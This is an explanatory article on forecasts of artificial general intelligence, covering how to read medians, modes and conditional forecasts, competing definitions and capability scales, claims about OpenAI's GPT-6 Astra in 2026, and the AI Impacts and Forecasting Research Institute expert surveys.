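# AGI timeline forecasts: why short and long estimates differ, and what changes when the capability level is fixed

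## What a forecast of AGI says

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across a wide range of cognitive work, and an AGI timeline is a forecast of when it will arrive. As of late 2026, timelines differ by decades. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, thinks AGI is already here, as Revell reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026). Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a modest form of AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. The median answer from a panel of experts polled in spring 2026 was 2050, assuming AGI arrives this century, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

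Some of that gap comes from the vagueness of the term "AGI". A few days before Huang spoke, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" while conceding that AGI is a "gray, fuzzy thing", as Siegler recounts in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). Neither man offered a definition or a test, as the AGI Society points out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). But even two people who agree exactly on what counts as AGI can misunderstand each other's forecasts, because a year alone doesn't show which feature of the forecast it is, such as the median or the most likely year, or what the forecaster assumed.

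### One forecaster, several true statements

A considered timeline is based on a probability distribution over years. The forecaster divides 100 percentage points among the years in which AGI might arrive, and may reserve some for the possibility that it never does. Here is an invented example of a forecast made at the end of 2026.

| Period | Chance that AGI arrives in this period | Chance that it has arrived by the end of the period |
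|---|---|---|
| 2027–2028 | 8% | 8% |
| 2029–2031 | 17% | 25% |
| 2032–2036 | 25% | 50% |
| 2037–2050 | 25% | 75% |
| 2051–2100 | 15% | 90% |
| Never | 10% | – |

The usual summary numbers come from the right-hand column. The median is the year in which the running total reaches 50%, here 2036, so the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived by the end of that year. The quartiles are the years in which the total reaches 25% and 75%, here 2031 and 2050. Other percentiles work the same way, and an "80% interval" normally runs from the 10th percentile to the 90th, leaving a 10% chance on each side. The mode is the most likely year. Suppose this forecaster's mode is 2030, with 7 of the 17 percentage points in its row, and that 2029 and 2031 get 5 each.

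So the same person can say, without changing their mind, that AGI probably won't come within five years, that there is a 25% chance it will, and that their median estimate is 2036. They could also say that 2030 is the most likely single year, although they give only a 20% chance that AGI arrives by the end of it.

AGI forecasts tend to peak early and have a long tail to the right, so the mode typically falls well before the median. The time a building job takes is skewed in the same way. A contractor whose planned steps add up to four months may sensibly promise the job in six, because many things can delay the work and very few can make it go much faster than planned.

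Confusing the mode with the median can make a forecast seem to change when it hasn't. The AI Futures Project is the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of runaway AI progress within a few years. In January 2026 it complained, in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, that the *Guardian*, the *Washington Post* and other papers had compared its old mode with the output of a new model run on median settings. The group took some of the blame because it had not displayed its old medians or its new mode prominently. A comparison of that kind would make the invented forecaster above seem to move from 2030 to 2036, even if the distribution hadn't changed.

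The scenario's title added to the confusion. When the writing began, 2027 was the median estimate of its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo. By publication his median had moved to 2028, and co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031. One of the team later defended the choice, arguing that a scenario may follow the most likely year if that year falls between the forecaster's 15th and 85th percentiles and the writers are open about it. That seems a fair rule for writing scenarios, but most people who heard the title didn't know about it.

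### Why forecasters rarely give a mean

To calculate the mean, or expected value, of a forecast, one multiplies each year by its probability and adds the results. This does not work for the forecaster in the table, because the last row gives 10% to "never", which is not a year. Treating "never" as infinity makes the mean infinite, and replacing it with a very distant year makes the mean depend on the year chosen.

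One can drop the row and scale the remaining 90 points back up to 100. Assuming AGI arrives, this gives a mean of about 2042 if the points lie evenly within each remaining period. This mean is still sensitive to how the forecaster spreads the latest points. If the forecaster spread the 15 points now on 2051–2100 evenly over 2051–2200 instead, the mean would be about eight years later, even though the median and the forecast up to 2050 would not change.

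Forecasters occasionally give a mean. At the end of 2011, Legg gave a log-normal distribution, which has a long right tail, with a mode of 2025 and a mean of 2028. The median of a log-normal distribution always lies between the mode and the mean. Legg's forecast has a mean because a log-normal distribution assigns no probability to AGI never arriving.

People who say AGI is "two years" away often don't specify whether they mean an expected value, a median or some other percentile, a problem Koby Lewis discusses in an April 2026 LessWrong post, *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?* According to a summary in PulseAugur's *AI experts clarify AGI timeline definitions, favoring median over mean*, Lewis thinks the median or another percentile is the more common and practical reading, partly because the expected value is undefined if AGI may never come. It is reasonable to assume that a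 forecast is a median unless the forecaster says otherwise, but this will sometimes be wrong. For example, a person who worries about AGI may say "it could be two years" because a 10% chance of something that large is worth talking about, and a listener may mistake two years for that person's median.

Stating the quartiles avoids most of this. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* does so for a related quantity, the delay between AI being able to do nine in ten knowledge-work jobs and AI clearly outclassing the greatest human minds in nine fields out of ten. It gives a 25% chance that the delay lasts less than one year, 50% less than four and 75% less than ten. These three numbers show how wide the forecast is and that it is skewed toward longer delays, because the upper quartile is six years from the median and the lower quartile is only three.

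Medians also make disagreement look larger than it is where a distribution is thin, because a small difference in probability there covers many years. If the forecaster in the table moved ten percentage points from the years before 2037 to "never", the median would jump from 2036 to 2042, but the probability of AGI by the end of 2036 would only fall from 50% to 40%. Two people who gave those probabilities would seem to roughly agree. When two forecasts have medians that are far apart, it helps to compare their probabilities for the same date.

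### What the forecaster assumed

A conditional forecast assumes that some other event will or won't happen. Two conditions matter a lot for AGI forecasts but often go unstated.

One is that AGI arrives at all. For the invented forecaster this hardly matters: without the 10% for "never", the median moves from 2036 to 2035. For the expert panel it matters more. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panelists how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of them would agree that AGI exists, and then in which year they expected this if it happened. The median expert put the chance at 80%. Given that it happens, the experts' answers were 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying through by 0.8 turns these into plain probabilities of 20%, 40% and 60%. On that reckoning the experts think AGI by 2050 somewhat less likely than not, and the even-odds year falls in the late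 2050s. (The sum is rough, since the median answer to one question times the median answer to another need not be the median of anything.)

The other condition is that nobody deliberately slows development, for example through government limits on training large models or an agreement among companies to wait. The AI Futures Project's supplementary material implied that its forecasts allowed for such slowdowns, but the forecasters had not thought much about them, and some explicitly assumed there would be none. Since August 2026, its forecasts have described what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The group considers this more informative than guessing how much slowing there will be.

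Assuming no slowdown is defensible, but it changes how to read the numbers. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance by 2036 if there is no slowdown, and a 30% chance to a slowdown long enough to rule out 2036. The chance that AGI exists by then is 0.7 times 50%, or 35%. The 35% is the relevant figure for predicting what the world will look like in 2036, while the 50% is relevant to how much time a government has if it does nothing. The panel's question doesn't assume full speed, so a panelist who expects regulation to slow development could give a later year for that reason alone, while agreeing with the AI Futures Project about the technology. If a slowdown does happen, the full-speed forecast will be very hard to score, because nobody will be able to observe what would have happened without the slowdown.

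A published number can also differ from the forecaster's own belief. One of the AI Futures Project's three forecasters ran the group's model and got a 70% chance that AI would take over coding at the leading companies by January 2030, and nearly 90% by January 2035. The forecaster thought these figures were too confident because the model leaves things out, and instead gives 60% and 80% for the same dates.

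### The case for broad timelines

In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, argues for holding a wide distribution over when AGI will arrive and planning across all of it. He thinks short versus long timelines is the wrong frame for most people. Smart, well-informed people have studied the question at length and still disagree. To settle on a narrow range of years, a person has to think it very unlikely that some of these peers see the question more clearly, even though a true peer would do so half the time.

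Most forecasters known for a particular date hold wide distributions. Ord's main example is Kokotajlo, a leading proponent of short timelines. Ord reproduces Kokotajlo's forecast for AI that can match or beat the best human experts at almost any cognitive task. The most likely year is 2028, but Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance that such AI arrives by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord imagines a smart policymaker hearing this explained properly and concluding that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen. Ord thinks that conclusion undersells the forecast but is still a better summary than "four years", which nearly everyone would hear as "three to five".

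In *AI Timelines* (2023), Kokotajlo debated two other forecasters, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil. All three estimated when AI could do 99% of the jobs that were then fully remote, and their medians were 4, 13 and 40 years away. Because they were forecasting the same milestone, different definitions of AGI can't explain much of that tenfold gap. Yet their probability curves have the same lopsided shape, stretched by different amounts, and overlap a good deal. Ord suggests that mixing them would be a reasonable approach, which in the simplest case means averaging the three probabilities for each year. His own distribution has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away.

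How much this should change anyone's forecast depends on whether the people who disagree are peers. A forecaster with good grounds for trusting one method over another can justify a narrower distribution. One commenter on Ord's post gives a 25% chance that AI research will be fully automated within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. The commenter reported that deferring to other experts made their distribution only a bit wider and its median correspondingly later. They usually publish numbers close to their view before deferring, so that forecasters don't end up copying one another. If others do the same, published forecasts will look somewhat narrower and further apart than what forecasters believe after taking other experts' views into account.

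For planning, Ord divides Kokotajlo's probability curve by US presidential term: 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for everything later. A planner who prepared only for the next term, because it is the most likely, would be unprepared in 65% of cases. Ord also criticizes officials who hear "nobody knows" and pick whichever date suits them. He compares them to a mayor who learns that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year but carries on as before because experts also find it credible that it won't. He thinks waiting for the uncertainty to clear is no better, since it probably won't clear until events are already under way.

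Ord also thinks slow projects can be worthwhile. A book needs about five years to have any effect, and he gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of coming sooner than that, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. The commenter with the five-year median agreed that distributions should be wide but concluded that most people should work on the early scenarios. The commenter's reasons were that those scenarios are riskier and more neglected, that it is easier to plan for a world that still resembles today's, and that work done for an early arrival tends to remain useful if arrival is late. Ord agrees that safety work is more neglected now than it will be later. A wide distribution rules out planning for a single date, but how to divide effort between scenarios also depends on how much good one can do in each.

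Ord avoids the bare term AGI and forecasts when AI will change civilisation, such as when it could take over from humanity if its aims were wrong, has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the pace of technological progress. Another commenter objected that these could happen at very different times and that each is vague. It would be hard to establish that AI "could" take over, or that people are permanently unemployable and not just out of work. People may argue for years about whether AI has crossed such a line, much as they already do about AGI.

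Ord accepted that the milestones are vague and could be reached at different times, but kept them because he wants to know by when work on AI risk has to be finished. A precise milestone, such as 99% of remote jobs, would require a second forecast of how that date relates to the deadline. It would also make the answer depend on the last 1% of jobs, some of which may stay with humans for reasons of legal responsibility or personal relationships, whatever AI can do. Ord's approach works well for somebody deciding whether to start a five-year project. It is much less useful for comparing his 2038 with Kokotajlo's 2030, or for finding out in 2040 which of them was closer, because both forecasts would have to be about the same event, defined in terms that an outsider could check.

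## Identify the capability level a forecast refers to

A definition of AGI that an outsider can check has to specify which tasks count, whose performance the AI must match, on what share of the tasks, and whether the AI must be in use or only exist. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which specifies the kind of task but little else. "Humans" could mean average workers or the best in each trade, "most" could mean 51% of tasks or 95% of wages, and it isn't clear whether physical work such as plumbing counts. Two forecasters who both use this definition may therefore be forecasting different events.

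### Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) compared the charter with eight other definitions in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*. They concluded that a scale would be more useful than a single threshold. They rate systems on performance, meaning how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality, meaning the range of tasks on which it reaches that level.

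| Level | Performance | Narrow systems at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 |
| 4: Exceptional (formerly "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | The chess computer Deep Blue, the Go program AlphaGo |
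| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins |

From level 2 up, the percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill. For example, a system is Competent at writing English if it does at least as well as the median adult who is fluent and literate in English.

A general system is rated at the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, even if it does better on a few. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its rivals "Emerging AGI" because they judged them Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other things, including mathematics. No level requires physical tasks, but a system must be able to learn new skills and know when to ask for help. It has to be capable of the work but doesn't have to be in use, because law or custom may keep people from using it long after it is good enough.

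Older definitions of AGI correspond to very different levels on this scale. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that existing chatbots were AGI, which corresponds to Emerging. Legg's original definition, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, corresponds to Competent. Morris and colleagues place the definition in OpenAI's charter at Exceptional, two levels above Competent, although a reader who takes "humans" in the charter to mean typical workers would place it at Competent.

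Autonomy is a third axis, which describes how people use a system. It ranges from a tool that handles small sub-tasks, through a consultant, a collaborator and an expert that leads the work, to an agent that works alone. Greater capability makes more autonomy feasible, but people can still use a very capable system with little autonomy. This affects comparisons between forecasts because OpenAI's definition requires a system to be "highly autonomous", while a system could reach any of the Levels of AGI and still act only when asked.

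The scale is inexact even though it uses percentiles, because Morris and colleagues don't say which tasks make up the test or what share of them a system must pass. They expect the share to be very high but probably below 100%, and leave the figure as an open research question. They do say that one can show a system falls short by finding things people can typically do that it can't. A forecast can move by years depending on how many such failures the forecaster allows, as in the earlier discussion of the last 1% of remote jobs.

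In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) proposed five degrees of generality, based on the number and variety of tasks an AI has mastered. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they objected that Morris and colleagues recognize only two categories, "narrow" and "general". An AI that handles all office work but can't follow a map fits neither category well.

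*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which sets out a method for judging AGI claims, commends the Levels for being explicit about autonomy. It faults them for having no procedure for changing the levels or their benchmarks, and for leaving both tied to the company that wrote them. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) builds on the Levels with a taxonomy of human cognitive abilities, arguing that existing benchmarks miss some of these abilities and lack solid comparisons with people. Without such comparisons, a statement that a system is at the 90th percentile is mostly a judgment.

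### Minimal and full AGI

Legg, who co-wrote the paper, now uses a scale with fewer levels. The Decoder reports that by "minimal AGI" he means an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. "Full AGI" covers the whole range of human cognition, including developing a new scientific theory or composing a symphony. Legg expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, so anyone who quotes his date for "AGI" without saying which one he meant could be wrong by that much.

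He also proposes a test for minimal AGI. The system would first have to pass a broad suite of typical human tasks. Teams of people with full access to every detail of the system would then search for weak points for months, and would have to find none.

It is hard to say whether minimal AGI is a higher or lower bar than Competent AGI. Most people can't read an X-ray, so minimal AGI doesn't have to either, while a Competent system would have to match the median person who can, if X-rays are among the tasks it has to pass. But minimal AGI is stricter about things everybody can do, because one persistent weakness in any of them would disqualify a system, while Competent AGI allows a few such weaknesses.

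### A score built from psychological tests

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI differently, as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a single well-educated adult, rather than the combined expertise of all such adults. To make this measurable, the paper uses Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which underlies most modern intelligence tests. Psychologists developed the theory by giving people many different tests and using statistics to find which results rise and fall together. It divides general intelligence into broad abilities, and each of those into narrower ones.

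Hendrycks and colleagues score an AI on ten broad abilities, each worth 10 points divided among narrower abilities. Mathematics, for example, has 2 points each for arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus. Retrieval from long-term memory has 6 points for fluency and 4 for not making things up. A grader tests the AI on tasks of each kind and adds up the points, and a total of 100% counts as AGI. The tasks are descriptions with examples, not a fixed set of questions, which makes it harder for companies to train for the test but also means that two graders can arrive at different totals.

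| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory: storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory: retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

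Mathematics, reasoning and hearing account for 19 of the 30 points GPT-5 gained. Neither model could store new experiences and recall them days later, so both scored zero for storage. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI companies can hide such a gap, for instance by giving a model a very long text each time instead of a real memory. They think people who mistake these workarounds for general ability will misjudge when AGI will arrive.

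The equal weighting is the obvious target for criticism, and Hendrycks and colleagues concede that other weights could be reasonable. If memory storage counted for 30% and the other nine abilities shared the remaining 70% equally, GPT-5's score would drop from 57% to 44%. Hendrycks and colleagues also say the total can mislead, because an AI that scored 90% with nothing for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing the scores for all ten abilities.

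*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues against using a plain average, because it lets strength in some abilities make up for an extreme deficit in another. In people, such a deficit usually causes serious trouble overall. The paper instead uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent, *p*. The standard formula raises each ability's score to the power *p*, takes the mean, and raises the result to the power 1/*p*. Setting *p* = 1 gives the plain average, and lowering *p* makes the weakest abilities count for more. At *p* = ½, GPT-5 scores 49% and GPT-4 scores 15%. At *p* = 0, where the formula becomes the geometric mean, a single zero makes the total zero, as happens for both models. The paper plots the result over a range of exponents and uses the area under the curve as the measure.

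An AI with full marks in every ability scores 100% under any weights and any exponent, so changing them doesn't change the capability level required for AGI. It does change estimates of how far away AGI is and forecasts that extend a line through past scores. A straight line through the overall scores of 27% and 57% reaches 100% between three and four years after GPT-5, but the line for memory storage is flat and never reaches 100%.

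A score for a current model would help, but in August 2026 the project page for *A Definition of AGI* still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5.

### Milestones in AI research

Some forecasters care mainly about when AI will speed up its own development, and they define their milestones accordingly. The AI Futures Project uses three, including the Automated Coder (AC) and the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). An AC is AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A SAR is, roughly, AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

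The highest of the three is top-expert-dominating AI, or TED-AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organization RAND, adds that these tasks include adapting to new situations and learning new skills. Kokotajlo's median of 2030 refers to this level. TED-AI is well above Exceptional AGI, because in a profession of a million people, 10,000 are at or above the 99th percentile, and few of them are top experts.

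The definitions of AC and SAR depend on what a company would give up, so they don't require choosing a benchmark. But companies seldom face that choice, and outsiders would have to take an insider's word for the answer. Neither milestone requires general intelligence. An Automated Coder could be very bad at everyday tasks unrelated to software. Hendrycks and colleagues say a similar milestone, "Recursive AI", which does all AI research and development without human input, could come before or after AGI.

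A technical term can refer to more than one capability level. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), a milestone in surveys of AI researchers, appears in the RAND report both as AI that can do most jobs as well as a typical person and as AI that outperforms people at every task. TED-AI is harder to achieve than the first version and probably easier than the second, which includes physical work.

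### Whether the AI exists, is in use, or has changed society

Sarma and colleagues divide the arrival of AGI into three stages. First, a system with the capability exists, probably inside the company that built it. Then people put it to work in widely used products and workflows. Finally, it begins to have measurable effects on productivity, jobs or national security. Computer scientists tend to forecast the first stage and economists the last. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major impact on labor until 2045 can therefore both be right.

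Fifteen years would not be a long delay by historical standards. American manufacturing showed sector-wide productivity gains only two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. But software spreads faster than wiring, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Sufficiently capable AI might also help with its own rollout. The length of the delay therefore has to be forecast too, and someone who cites slow economic change as evidence against an early AGI date is assuming that the delay will be short.

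The Levels of AGI, minimal and full AGI, and Hendrycks and colleagues' score all belong to the first stage. Ord's milestone, when half of all people are permanently unemployable, belongs to the last. The definition in OpenAI's charter could belong to either. As Morris and colleagues point out, AI must be in use to produce economic value, but a system may be able to do valuable work that nobody lets it do.

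### A worked case: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Brockman said in a briefing that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Headlines such as Constantin's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) omitted some of this caution. Brockman also told an interviewer, "For me personally, I do think we're there." On September 6, Huang posted that AGI had arrived. TechSpot (2026) noted that he had said so before.

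A week after the release, the AGI Society compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950. The society stresses that none of these tests is generally accepted. Readers can use this comparison and some later evidence to check the claim against one definition at a time.

Astra clearly meets the least demanding definitions of AGI. If the chatbots of 2023 were Emerging AGI, so is Astra. Agüera y Arcas told Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that he still thinks AGI came with the first large language models. He treats generality as separate from skill, so he counts the early language models as general even though they were barely articulate, and a pocket calculator as narrow even though it is superhuman at arithmetic.

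The consultancy Forrester also thinks AGI is here. In August 2025 it published criteria for a first stage, "competent AGI", and in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* it judges that Astra just meets them. But Forrester's first stage requires only effective work within a specific domain, under close supervision. Morris and colleagues use "competent" for a system that matches the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, a far more demanding standard.

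ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles without instructions, in which the player has to explore, work out the goal and plan. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports very different scores for the same model in two setups. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup, where it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. At a low reasoning setting, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%. The AGI Society adds that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. This is good evidence that Astra can learn unfamiliar tasks within a session, provided its reasoning is preserved between requests. ARC Prize cautions that even a perfect score would not prove that a system is AGI.

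Astra's other results are uneven. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, three years after Morris and colleagues named mathematics as a weakness of language models. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These scores are shares of the available marks, so we can't use them to place Astra on the Levels of AGI without knowing how skilled adults do on the same tasks.

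Comparing models with employees gives more direct evidence of their capability level. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including a newer version of Astra, on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard the group sets for its employees. Tasks from one employer can't show that Astra falls short of Competent AGI, since that level allows for some failures. But the results are strong evidence that Astra isn't TED-AI, which has to equal top experts at virtually everything.

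Several definitions remain untested:

- Legg's test for minimal AGI includes months of searching for weak points, so nobody could have completed it within days of the release. Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would "eat my hat" if people didn't find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. This is a prediction about how such a search would go.
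- OpenAI has a benchmark for economically valuable work, GDPval, but reported no result for Astra, as EconoTimes (2026) noted. Whether Astra satisfies the company's own charter is therefore open.
- For the imitation game, and for the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something its designers can't explain from its design, the AGI Society had evidence only from earlier GPT models.
- The coffee test asks a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee, as Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* describes it. The nearest thing Astra has done may be a painting of the Golden Gate Bridge. An OpenAI employee gave it a cheap robot arm and some brushes, and the results were astonishingly good after five iterations, according to Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. Finding the coffee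 in an unfamiliar kitchen is a different sort of problem.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who rejected Huang's claim, prefers a list of ten tasks he drew up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. Success at eight of them would be strong evidence of generality. Forrester objects that several of the tasks describe something closer to superintelligence, and accuses critics of moving the goalposts. That accusation is somewhat fair to critics who made the test harder after seeing Astra's results, but less fair to those who have always used AGI to mean a high level of capability. Readers can distinguish the two groups by checking what each critic wrote before the results.

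It also matters which system a claim is about. Within days of Brockman's and Huang's statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, a stronger internal model produced the proposed proof, and Astra formalized and verified it. The AGI Society rightly declines to credit Astra with the stronger model's work. But the internal model is more relevant to a forecast of when AGI first exists anywhere.

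Some objections to Astra concern how it works rather than its capability level. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system shouldn't need to read the entire internet or use so much computing power. Morris and colleagues deliberately exclude how a system works from their criteria. Ben Goertzel, another pioneer, said Astra only does faster what he could do himself, and lacks a creative spark. This would count against full AGI, but an AI that does what Goertzel does, only faster, would do well by the standard of the median skilled adult.

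### The definitions in order of difficulty

Some thresholds have a definite order. Expert AGI must meet every requirement for Competent AGI, and TED-AI must equal the best AI researchers because AI research is a cognitive task. In other cases, one definition requires more breadth and the other more skill, so the order depends on what AI learns first. The table runs roughly from easiest to hardest and also includes the threshold used by LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel.

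| Threshold | What it takes | How certain its place is | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging AGI | An unskilled person's level, over a wide range of tasks | Firm | Met |
| Forrester's competent AGI | Useful work in one domain, under close supervision | Uncertain: more skill than Emerging, less breadth | Barely met |
| Automated Coder | A company would sooner lose its engineers | Uncertain: could come after Competent AGI | Unknown to outsiders |
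| Minimal AGI | Everything people typically do, with no weak points | Uncertain: could be harder than Competent AGI | Untested |
| Competent AGI | 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks | Firm only against the other Levels | Not shown |
| AGI Score of 100% | Full marks in all ten abilities | Uncertain: moderate skill, but no gaps allowed | No score |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Preferable to a team of the best human researchers | Firm below TED-AI, otherwise uncertain | Not shown |
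| Expert AGI | 90th percentile on most tasks | Firm only against the other Levels | Not shown |
| LEAP's threshold | – | Uncertain: could be harder than Exceptional AGI | Not shown |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforming humans at most valuable work | Uncertain: anywhere from Competent to Exceptional | Untested |
| Exceptional AGI | 99th percentile on most tasks | Firm below TED-AI | Not shown |
| Full AGI | The whole range of human cognition | Uncertain: could be harder than TED-AI | Not shown |
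| TED-AI | Top experts' level at virtually all cognitive tasks | Firm above Exceptional AGI | Not met |
| HLMI | – | Uncertain: two definitions in use | Not met on the stricter one |
| Artificial superintelligence | Better than every human over a wide range of tasks | Uncertain against HLMI | Not met |

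## Read the surveys and forecasting panels

Group forecasts depend less on one person's quirks, but they still refer to a particular capability level, and small changes in a question can move the answer by decades. The main group forecasts of AGI come from surveys of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), and from Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter predictions.

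| Forecasters | Date | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,714 AI researchers (AI Impacts) | October 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| 774 AI researchers (AI Impacts) | October 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
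| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| About 1,800 Metaculus users | Mid-2026 | One system passes four tests ("weak" AGI) | September 2027 |
| About 1,900 Metaculus users | Late 2026 | One system passes four harder tests, including a robotics task ("strong" AGI) | April 2030 |

### The AI Impacts survey

In October 2023, AI Impacts emailed researchers who had published at any of six leading AI venues the year before. The emails reached about 18,500 working addresses, and 2,778 people took part, a response rate of 15%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) gives the full results. The journal version came out in October 2025, so a 2025 citation makes the forecasts look two years newer than they are. According to Sarma and colleagues, the 2023 survey was still the most recent large expert survey in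 early 2026.

The researchers asked about human-level AI in two ways, giving each question to a random subset of respondents. One question was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when machines, without human help, can do every task better than human workers and at lower cost. This is the stricter of the two definitions of HLMI in use. The other question was about full automation of labor (FAOL), which arrives when people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. For both questions, respondents had to disregard work in which being human is an advantage, such as jury service, and consider whether automation was feasible, not whether it would be adopted.

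AI Impacts had put both questions to researchers in 2016 and 2022 as well. These are the years in which the combined forecast reached 50%:

| Survey | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The HLMI date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022 and then by 13 years between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. The 2023 respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and FAOL a 10% chance by 2037.

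Each of these dates is the year in which the average of the respondents' probability curves reached 50%, which can differ a lot from the median respondent's own median. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, and Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points before averaging the curves. They coded an answer of "never" as 100 million years, so a person who gave it adds almost nothing to the average in any year that matters. If one respondent in five thought an event would never happen, the other four would have to average 62.5% to bring the group to 50%. A minority of strong skeptics can therefore delay the combined date by many years.

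The confidence band around the 2023 curve in the paper's chart is narrow because the sample was large, even though individual researchers disagreed widely.

### The 69-year gap between HLMI and FAOL

Respondents in all three surveys put FAOL more than sixty years after HLMI, but it should arrive before HLMI or at about the same time. An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, they can presumably do every occupation.

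The AI Impacts FAOL question told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption. Sarma and colleagues describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, which would explain a long delay but doesn't match what the survey asked. The researchers assigned the two questions at random, so the questions are also unlikely to have reached different sorts of people.

That leaves the wording and its context. The most plausible explanation for most of the gap is a framing effect, in which people answer the same question differently because of how it is presented. Grace and colleagues are more cautious. They don't know the cause, and they call the gap a framing effect only insofar as HLMI and FAOL refer to the same event. The two may differ for respondents who think a job involves more than the tasks one could list for it. Also, only the HLMI respondents had to assume that science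 would continue without major disruption. Before the FAOL respondents gave a date for all jobs, they forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of that occupation may well have led some of them to give a later date.

The question format also affected the forecasts. Half the respondents were given fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and supplied the years. The other half were given fixed dates, such as 10 or 20 years ahead, and supplied the probabilities. For HLMI, the fixed-probability group's forecast reached 50% in 17 years, or 2040, and the fixed-date group's reached 50% in 34 years, or 2057. The headline figure of 2047 combines the two forecasts.

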